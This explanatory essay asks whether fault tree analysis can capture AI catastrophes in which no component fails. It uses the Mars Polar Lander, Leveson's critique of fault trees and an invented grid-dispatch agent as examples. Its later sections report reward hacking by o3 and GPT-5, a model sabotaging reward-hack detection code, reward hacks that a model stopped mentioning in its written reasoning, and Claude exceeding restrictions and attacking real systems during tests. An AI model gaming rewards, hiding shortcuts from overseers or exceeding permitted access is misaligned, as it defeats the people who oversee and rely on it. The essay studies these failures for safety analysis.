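# Fault trees and AI catastrophe without component failure

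## Fault trees and misaligned optimizers

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a particular disaster could happen in a system. The analyst names the disaster, works backwards to the events that could cause it, and draws the result as a branching diagram, the fault tree. Engineers use it for spacecraft, nuclear reactors and other systems whose worst accidents are too rare or too harmful to learn about by waiting for them to happen.

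It is uncertain how well fault trees can analyze catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI system could cause a disaster by effectively pursuing the wrong goal, even if every part of the larger system, including the AI, did what its specification or training called for. Critics who treat safety as a property of whole systems argue that fault trees miss such losses.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces fault tree analysis to the American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo project, the calculated probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home was so low that NASA avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry turned to these calculations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory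 Commission then published what became the standard text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

### How a fault tree works

The top event of a fault tree is the one undesired outcome that the tree is meant to explain. Vesely and colleagues give examples ranging from an airliner crash with several hundred deaths to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key. A top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. The tree includes only events that contribute to the top event and seem credible to the analyst, so it is never a model of everything that can go wrong.

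Below the top event the analyst writes its immediate causes and joins them to it with a gate. Two kinds of gate do nearly all the work:

- Under an **OR gate**, the upper event occurs if at least one of the lower events occurs.
- Under an **AND gate**, the upper event occurs only if all of the lower events occur.

The inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the event above it. For example, "the valve is closed because of a hardware failure" and "the valve is closed because of a human error" are two versions of "the valve is closed". The inputs to an AND gate are events that together cause the one above it. A site loses all its direct-current power, for instance, when both diesel generators and the battery fail.

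The analyst repeats the step for each lower event and stops at basic events, which need no further analysis. The handbooks have other symbols for events left undeveloped or expected in normal operation. A basic event can be a hardware failure, a human error, a software error or any other fault, and a fault need not be the failure of a part. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the highest level for which data exist, usually a major component such as a pump or a motor-operated valve, because finer detail tends to add more uncertainty than it removes.

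A finished fault tree can be large, and its most useful product is a list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is any combination of basic events that produces the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a combination that no longer does so. Analysts look first at minimal cut sets with a single member, because that event alone is enough to cause the disaster.

All of this is qualitative. Probabilities come in afterwards, if the analyst wants them and can find them.

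### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose that a pumping station keeps a low-lying town dry during storms. It has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and both draw on the same power supply. The top event is "no water leaves the station during a 24-hour storm". Ignoring the pipes, the tree looks like this:

```
No water leaves the station            [AND]
 |
 +-- Pump 1 delivers no water          [OR]
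 |     +-- A: pump 1 fails to run
 |     +-- C: the power supply fails
 |
 +-- Pump 2 delivers no water          [OR]
       +-- B: pump 2 fails to run
       +-- C: the power supply fails
```

In the usual notation a plus sign stands for OR and a dot for AND, so the tree is the expression (A + C) · (B + C). Multiplying out gives four combinations: A · B, A · C, C · B and C · C. The last is simply C. Since C is enough by itself, A · C and C · B contain an event they do not need, and they drop out. Two minimal cut sets remain:

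| Minimal cut set | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | The power supply fails | 0.001 |
| A · B | Both pumps fail to run | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |

The probabilities are invented, but real ones often come from failure rates. A pump that fails on average once in 1,200 running hours has a probability of about 24/1,200, or 0.02, of failing during a 24-hour storm. The exact formula is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is the time, and it is very nearly λt when λt is small. The best evidence for a rate is a record of the same component in the same use, and the weakest is a general reliability handbook.

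To get the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies within each minimal cut set and then adds up the sets:

P(top event) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0004 = 0.0014

That is about one storm in 700. The sum double-counts storms in which the supply and both pumps all fail, but these are so rare that correcting for them only lowers the figure to 0.0013996. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this shortcut the rare event approximation and recommend a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 0.1. Any error in the approximation is an overestimate.

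The multiplication can introduce a larger error, because 0.02 × 0.02 assumes that the pumps fail independently, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails. But mud that clogs one pump in a bad storm may well clog the other. If pump 2 has a one-in-ten chance of stopping once pump 1 has stopped, the pair contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the total more than doubles, to 0.003. If pump 2 always stops when pump 1 does, it adds no protection, and the total is about 0.021, fifteen times the first answer.

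Analysts know this mistake well, and they correct it by entering the shared cause as a separate basic event, or by defining the second event as "B, given that A has occurred" and using the matching probability. A shared cause can outweigh everything else in a tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a design example of a sample container with redundant seals. Independent failures of the seals contribute a probability of 2 in a billion, while a single common cause contributes 1 in 100,000, or 5,000 times as much.

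The tree above already handles one dependency correctly, the shared power supply. An analyst who overlooked it might multiply together the two pumps' probabilities of delivering no water (about 0.021 each) and get 0.00044. This is less than a third of the right answer, because the two branches share event C.

The numbers also help decide where to spend money. Adding a second, independent power supply, as good as the first and able to run either pump, would reduce the total failure probability to about 0.0004. Halving the failure probability of both pumps would reduce it only to 0.0011. People draw fault trees in large part to make comparisons like this, which remain valid even when the absolute figures are rough, provided that the tree contains the right events and the analyst has not multiplied the probabilities of correlated events as if they were independent.

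### Optimizers and wrong goals

AI safety researchers use the word "optimizer" more narrowly than it is used in everyday speech. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A program that compares thousands of delivery routes and picks the shortest is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even if it reliably keeps water in, because a person, not the cap, searched for an object that would do this. A system's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether it is an optimizer, because that depends on how it works internally.

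The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or, depending on the context, society as a whole. A misaligned optimizer is an AI system that searches effectively for ways to achieve a goal other than the one its designers intended, so the trouble does not come from a weak or broken search.

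A wrong goal can get into a system in two main ways. One is goal misspecification, in which the written objective or reward differs from what the designers wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. More careful drafting can only partly solve this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a foolproof objective might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, a difficulty that also arises in contracts between people.

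In goal misgeneralization, a system learns an unintended goal even though the reward was correct on the training cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains the first demonstrations of the effect. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. The agent could still get through the level, and the paper distinguishes this from the more familiar case in which a system loses its abilities in unfamiliar surroundings.

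The agent may not have been an optimizer in the strict sense. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires only that a system behave as though it were optimizing an unintended goal, and an agent could do that by habit, without any internal search. The difference matters for a risk model because a system that searches can find courses of action that nobody has seen it take.

A system can have both defects at once, but either is enough to give it a wrong goal.

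### A blackout in which nothing breaks

The following sections use an invented example in which a utility hands the dispatch of power on a regional grid to an AI agent. Every five minutes the agent sets how much each local power station produces and how much power the region imports. It is built as an optimizer, which means it searches through possible dispatch plans and picks the one with the best predicted score. The setting is not far-fetched, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts energy grids among the critical environments in which the behaviour of an AI system matters most.

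The utility scores the agent only on recorded outage minutes, with fewer being better. The utility records region-wide emergencies in a separate register, so they do not affect the score. The designers wanted a reliable electricity supply, and in ordinary years recorded outage minutes had been a reasonable measure of it.

The region imports power over three equal lines, each with a limit of 1,000 megawatts. Human dispatchers used to keep total imports below 2,000 megawatts so that if one line dropped out, the other two could carry everything. When demand rose further, they started expensive local stations, and when those ran short, they cut off a few districts in turn for twenty minutes each, which were recorded as outage minutes. The agent finds that it can avoid these outages by importing more. Spare capacity on the lines would help only in the kind of emergency that the score leaves out,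 so keeping it doesn't raise the agent's score, and the agent regularly runs the lines at 950 megawatts or more. Outage minutes fall, which pleases the utility. Every instruction respects the limit of each line, but nobody included the dispatchers' habit of keeping a margin in the agent's specification.

Then, on a hot afternoon, air conditioning pushes demand up between two of the agent's instructions, and the load on one line passes 1,000 megawatts. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line before it overheats, trips as designed. The load shifts to the other two lines, which must now carry about 1,500 megawatts each, and their relays trip as well. The local stations are far too small to supply the region alone, so their own protection disconnects them and the region goes dark. The relays have protected the lines from damage and the agent has done what its score rewarded, so the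 engineers who inspect the equipment afterwards find no broken part.

The physics in this story is ordinary. On a hot day in September 2011, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line set off a blackout in the American Southwest that left millions of people without air conditioning. FERC and NERC (2012), the US energy regulator and the North American reliability organisation, stressed that this loss was not the sole cause, because operators should run such a grid so that it withstands the loss of any one line. The same line had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without causing a cascade. Whether a routine trip becomes a blackout depends on the state of the rest of the grid at that moment, and in the invented case the agent had chosen that state.

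As described here, this is an example of goal misspecification, because the score left out something the designers cared about. Goal misgeneralization could lead to the same outcome. Suppose the utility had counted every blackout in full but trained the agent only on mild summers. In those summers, avoiding small outages also kept the region supplied, so the agent could have learned to pursue the first goal rather than the second.

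An analyst assessing this grid in advance would put "the region loses power" at the top of a fault tree and list the causes underneath. But it is far from obvious what the causes are when the relays, the lines and the agent have all performed their functions. Can a fault tree represent this loss? If it can do so only poorly, what represents it better?

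## Accidents in which every part met its specification

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that losses like the invented blackout are a separate class of accident, and that engineers who look for broken parts will miss them. Her examples come from spacecraft and chemical plants, not AI systems. Her argument starts with the definition of "failure".

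### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) says that a component fails when it does not or cannot perform its intended function. The component's requirements define that function. A part that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even if they call for something that harms the wider system. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in so short a distance.

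Reliability is the probability that a part meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can assess a valve's reliability by studying the valve. But as Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), nobody can tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what the plant's other parts do.

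People who write requirements may overlook a situation, or give each of two parts a sensible instruction without noticing what the parts will do together. Every part can then be perfectly reliable while the system is unsafe. Leveson calls a loss that results from this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail.

Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It is not necessary because a system with unreliable parts can be designed to fail into a harmless state. Operators who ignore a written procedure are unreliable by definition, yet some have prevented accidents by doing so. The more important half of her claim is that high reliability is not sufficient. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that nuclear plants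 of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse.

The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedies for failure, better parts and spares, do not correct a wrong requirement. A better computer will carry out a bad instruction more dependably, and a spare with the same instruction will carry it out too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, trace most software-related accidents to errors in the requirements and conclude that redundancy does not protect against them. In the grid example, a second dispatch agent scored on the same outage minutes would load the import lines just as heavily as the first.

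### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, and none arrived afterwards. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre responsible for the mission, investigated the possible causes. The account below follows the board's March 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*.

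The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface while the craft still hung from its parachute. The engines were to power the last part of the descent and had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. Each leg therefore carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the first leg to touch down would trigger the shutdown.

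The jolt of unfolding also made the sensors briefly signal contact. In tests, these false signals lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always register, and one of less than 10 never would. A signal between those lengths would register only if two readings fell within it, so a 15-millisecond signal had about an even chance.

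To protect against this, the system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. They also required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was meant to keep the load on the processor constant, since sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. But the programmers worked from a separate software specification, which did not include the 12-metre rule.

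The software recorded a touchdown when the legs unfolded, and it kept the record. About a minute later the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, and the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. The software was now enabled to act on the recorded touchdown, and it shut down the engines. The lander, descending at about 13 metres per second, fell the remaining 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour.

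This account is a well-supported reconstruction. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal lasting 25 milliseconds or more, long enough to guarantee that the engines would stop. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but could not rule out other causes without flight data. The board judged six other causes plausible, including a micrometeoroid strike on the heat shield.

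The spacecraft was lost, but if the reconstruction is right, its software met the requirement given to its programmers, which was to report a landing after two consecutive positive readings from any sensor not marked as bad. The sensor noise was normal and expected, and the engines stopped on command from the software. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the legs, software, engines and all other components performed correctly.

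That verdict holds only if the program is judged by its software specification. The program did not meet the system requirements one level up, because it used data from far above 40 metres. JPL therefore writes of software errors where Leveson sees none. The two accounts agree on every fact about the code but differ over which requirements the software had to meet.

### A gearbox alarm at a chemical plant

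Leveson takes a simpler example from the safety writer Trevor Kletz, an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that kept the reaction from overheating. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant.

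One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, as required. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Low oil is a fault, but it doesn't overheat a reactor. The damage came from an instruction that is sensible at most times but dangerous just after catalyst has been added. A safety newsletter on the website of IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recounts the same accident to warn people against treating a computer as a "black box" that will do what they want without their having to understand it.

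### Faults that are not failures

A fault-tree analyst could reply that the method has allowed for such cases since at least 1981. In a handbook published that year, Vesely and colleagues use "fault" for any undesired state or event in the tree and "failure" only for a component that does not work properly. Every failure is therefore a fault, but some faults occur in components that are working properly. For example, a relay may close at the wrong moment because something upstream sent it a wrong signal, and this may leave the circuit in a dangerous state even though the relay worked as it should.

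They give two more examples in which no equipment breaks. In one, a leaf of a drawbridge suddenly flips up a few feet because the attendant gave the command at the wrong time. In the other, from the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer a message by a mounted messenger, then an amended message by a second rider, and then a further amendment by a third. All three arrived, but in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result.

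The handbook sorts the faults of a component into three categories:

- A **primary fault** occurs under conditions that the component should be able to withstand. A pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld.
- A **secondary fault** occurs under conditions beyond those for which the component was designed. The tank bursts above its rated pressure.
- A **command fault** is the proper operation of a component at the wrong time or in the wrong place. An arming device in a warhead closes too soon because it has received a premature signal.

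Whenever an event in the tree could consist of a component failure, analysts are supposed to put an OR gate under it and consider primary, secondary and command faults in turn. The early shutdown of the lander's engines is a textbook command fault, since the engines stopped when commanded, but the command came while the lander was still 40 metres too high.

The handbook's "No Miracles" rule bears even more directly on accidents without failures. If a component would pass trouble along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it does work normally, and may not count on a lucky breakdown to stop the sequence. In the grid example, the analyst assumes that the relays on the two remaining lines trip as designed once the first line has gone. If a component would block the trouble by working normally, the tree must include whatever defeats the component. An analyst applying the rule to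 the lander would assume that the engines obey the shutdown command and that a sensor that has stopped giving a false signal passes its check.

The messengers example is the best answer to Leveson because it is the only real component interaction accident among these examples. Each rider delivered his message, and the harm came from the order in which the messages arrived. The relay closed at the wrong time because an upstream part malfunctioned, and the bridge closed at the wrong time because its attendant made a mistake. An analyst who traces either command back to its source will find something that went wrong in a single part of the system.

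### The lander as a fault tree

The notation can hold the loss of the lander without much trouble:

```
The descent engines stop 40 metres up              [AND]
 |
 +-- The software holds a false touchdown record   [AND]
 |     +-- A: a sensor signals contact on two
 |     |      readings in a row as the legs unfold
 |     +-- B: the software is already recording
 |     |      contacts at that height
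 |     +-- C: the software does not clear the
 |            record before using it
 |
 +-- D: the radar detects 40 metres and the
        software enables engine shutdown
```

All four events at the bottom of this tree can occur without a component failing. A is the normal behaviour of the sensors. B follows from the requirement to keep the processor load constant, and C was compatible with the software specification. D happens on every successful descent.

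The tree has a single minimal cut set, A · B · C · D. B and C were fixed features of the program, present on every flight, and D was almost certain if the lander got that far. The probability of the top event was therefore about that of A, which the leg tests suggest was high. The number of events in a cut set is a poor guide to risk when most of them are certain or almost certain to occur. A cut set of four usually means low risk when the events are independent random failures. If each had a probability of 1 in 100, all four would occur together once in 100 million descents.

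The tree also shows that removing any one of A, B and C would have protected the engines from this particular sequence, without making any component more reliable. The engineers on the 2001 mission removed C by adding one line of code that resets the record every time the software reads the sensor.

The analyst could also extend the branches further down, adding an event beneath C for the sentence missing from the specification, and another beneath that for the reviewers who did not notice it was missing. Dulac and colleagues regard a tree as shorthand for several chains of events, and Leveson objects that the starting point of any such chain is arbitrary, because the analyst could always add an earlier event. The lander tree's starting points are arbitrary in this way, but that matters less to someone deciding how to change the code than to someone deciding how to change the organisation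 that wrote it.

### Where the criticism holds

Leveson's wording leaves room for a tree like this, because she writes that fault trees are inadequate "if they focus on component failure". Her 2004 paper also criticizes practice rather than the notation. She says many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which she calls useless and misleading because the software in most such accidents operated just as its engineers intended. The handbook's first ground rule would also exclude that box, since it requires the analyst to state precisely what the fault is and when it occurs.

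But the handbook also encourages the habit she criticises. Vesely and colleagues write that an analyst works downwards until the tree ends in "basic component failures of one sort or another". They also suggest calling an event a failure once the analyst has decided not to analyse it further. B and C would then both count as software failures, although the software's specification allowed them. The handbook's definitions cover the lander because they allow any fault as a basic event, but its instructions for finishing a tree lead the analyst to look for broken parts.

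Analysts who have to calculate a probability are also tempted to leave out events such as the loss of a sentence from a specification, because they have no failure rate for them. They do have data on ordinary hardware. Active components such as pumps and relays generally fail more than once in 10,000 demands, and passive ones such as pipes are commonly 100 to 1,000 times more reliable. Leveson objects to putting probabilities on design errors at all. If analysts leave such events out, the total probability covers only the ways in which parts can break.

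An analyst also has to think of an interaction before adding it to a fault tree. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree succeeds only if the analyst has a clear and complete understanding of the system. The step-by-step search for immediate causes helps somewhat. An analyst who starts from "the engines stop early" would ask what makes the software send the command. One condition is a recorded touchdown, which raises the question of how a touchdown could be recorded before the lander has landed.

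Some evidence suggests that this kind of search finds design errors. According to JPL, a fault-tree analysis after the loss led engineers to examine the code that was supposed to switch the lander to a backup receiver if no commands arrived. They discovered that if the main receiver broke during descent, the code would never make the switch, because it first waited for a command to arrive after landing. Reviews and tests before launch had missed the error. The board suggested that future projects consider drawing fault trees before they plan spacecraft tests.

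That search had an advantage, however, because the engineers already knew that the lander was silent and were looking for anything that could explain it. An engineer found the touchdown error by accident during a test on the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it after noticing the mistake, and was surprised when the software shut down the engines anyway. Leveson's alternative to fault trees, STPA, starts from commands that would be unsafe in some situation, so the analyst has to ask about an early shutdown even if no part seems likely to break.

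Before the launch, different people held the facts needed to draw the lander's fault tree. A test on 16 June 1997 gave an indication of the false signals, but reviewers did not consider them when they went through the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at that meeting. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The mechanical engineers could have supplied event A, and the programmers B and C, but somebody had to know about all three to join them under an AND gate.

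An analyst of the invented grid would need a similar mix of knowledge. The engineers who protect the lines could explain when the relays trip and where the load goes next, but only the people who designed the agent's score could explain that a region-wide blackout doesn't lower it.

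## Deciding whether a misaligned AI system has failed

The agent in the hypothetical blackout did what its score rewarded, so the utility's engineers could say it worked as designed, while the people who wanted reliable power could say it failed. Both can be right, because "as designed" has several meanings for a system that learns its behaviour.

A pump that has failed in one sense of the word has usually failed in the others. Someone writes down what the pump must deliver, a factory builds it, and an inspector checks it against the specification. Nobody specifies the behaviour of a trained AI system in this way. The designers write an objective, turn it into a program that scores behaviour, and let a training procedure adjust the system until it scores well. Part of what the designers intended can be lost at each step.

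### Four meanings of "as designed"

The behaviour of a trained system can match, or fail to match, any of these:

- **The intention** is what the designers wanted to happen, whether or not anyone wrote it down.
- **The written objective** is what the specification or the instructions ask for in words.
- **The coded reward** is what the scoring software actually gives points for.
- **The training result** is the behaviour that the training procedure reliably produces, given that reward and those training cases.

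Engineers who define failure as a departure from requirements, as Leveson does, normally compare the system with its written objective. The grid agent met that objective, so by this test it has not failed. It also matched the coded reward and the training result, and departed only from the intention behind the objective.

The training result is an odd standard for judging failure because a system can hardly violate it. If ten training runs produce the same bad habit, the habit is the training result, so a system with that habit meets the standard. Comparing a system with this standard is still useful because it shows whether training a replacement would help.

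### A boat race and a coin

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the agent on points. The agent found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

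Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. In one case, the instruction was to score points and the software counted them correctly, so only the intention behind it went unmet.

By contrast, the agent that ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level failed to meet the intention, the written objective and the coded reward, all of which required reaching the coin. It matched only the training result, because the training levels did not distinguish "go to the coin" from "go to the end".

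An analyst can therefore accurately call the coin agent a failed component, but not the boat agent. A misaligned system has not necessarily failed. A system with a misspecified goal tends to meet its written requirements, while one that has misgeneralized its goal violates them, though only in situations that its training did not cover.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Specification gaming by language models is usually called reward hacking, and it often involves cheating on a programming task. METR, an independent evaluator, measured it in 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a program and looked up the answer that the grading software had already computed. METR thought the rates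 differed mainly because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. If so, the rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task and is not a fixed property of the model.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately separated the written objective from the coded reward by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written request. An honest programmer would fail these tests, so any pass is evidence of a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version.

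An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 looked at what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat in real coding environments from the development of Claude, the company's AI assistant, then trained it in them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. In 12% of runs of one test, it sabotaged code meant to detect reward hacking. The coded reward had depended only on passing the programming tests, so the sabotage was a by-product of training, as running to the end of the level was for the coin agent. When the researchers brought the written objective into line with the reward, by telling the model during training that shortcuts were acceptable, it kept taking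 them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Real cases do not always divide into faults and wrong goals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google avoids penalising that text because a model might learn to keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

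Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on the model. During training, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

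The misplaced penalty was an ordinary fault, because part of the training software did something its designers had decided against. Training then worked normally and made the penalised text rarer. An investigator who found the fault could correct it, and future models would probably be more open about their shortcuts. But the model was taking shortcuts before the penalty had any effect, so correcting the penalty would not remove the shortcuts.

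### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from outside the training process. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around a web tool's limits. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It is often hard to tell whether this broke a written rule. According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the cases. Anthropic also notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

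Four more serious incidents began with a false statement in the instructions for a series of security exercises, which stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The lander's programmers similarly worked from a specification that lacked a sentence.

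The connection alone does not seem to explain the attacks. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked those systems. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned, but notes that they never departed from the exercises and sometimes tried to stop. The UK AI Security Institute later tested the same model with internet access it had enabled on purpose, not through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions, with effects on real people and organisations, in 9 of the 43 runs.

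The table shows which standards the behaviour met in each case:

| Case | Intention | Written objective | Coded reward | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented grid agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boat that circles in a lagoon | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Agent that ignores the moved coin | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shortcuts by o3 and GPT-5 | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 experiment | No | No | Not scored | Yes |
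| Unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Claude working around restrictions | No | Often unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude attacking real systems in security tests | No | In part | Unknown | Unknown |

The intention column is the same in every row because misalignment is a mismatch with the intention. The training column is the least certain, since a behaviour counts as reliable only if it recurs when someone repeats the training, and retraining a large model is expensive.

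None of these cases was a catastrophe. Most took place in games or tests, and Anthropic describes the impact of the actions in its October report as minimal. After the security incidents, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low. The cases do show that capable systems commonly score well without achieving the intended goal, which is the first step in the invented blackout. They don't show how often that step leads to a large loss, which depends on what the system controls and which safeguards surround it.

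### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Suppose the utility tests one agent until satisfied with its behaviour, then installs a copy in every district. Leveson's argument implies that the tests would not be enough, and experiments with teams of AI agents support her.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One agent managed the project, and the other eight each wrote part of the program. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, which is impossible. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. At $4,000 per patient treated and $500 per patient discharged, even a perfect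 selection would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The agents had to decide what to give up, and the teams tended to give up safety. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

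Part of the trouble was that no agent checked the assembled program. Averaged across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. An AI model labelled these behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

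The coders in these teams tended to keep to their own modules even when they saw a problem elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also do harm. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any module. This changed only how the work was organised, not the model.

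The agents in that study all worked for the same employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user and had the agents share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. Across 77 scenarios, they compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, they achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

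The group orders are closer to the case of the general whose messages arrived in the wrong order. One user would ask for something specific, such as only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of them, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated runs that had gone wrong, with and without a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order matched the request in 73% of the repeated runs with the rule and 46% of those without it.

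However, individual agents were also at fault. In at least 65% of team runs with each model, an agent made an edit that overrode the request, and the Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. The results show that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but they do not show that every agent in a bad team met its requirements.

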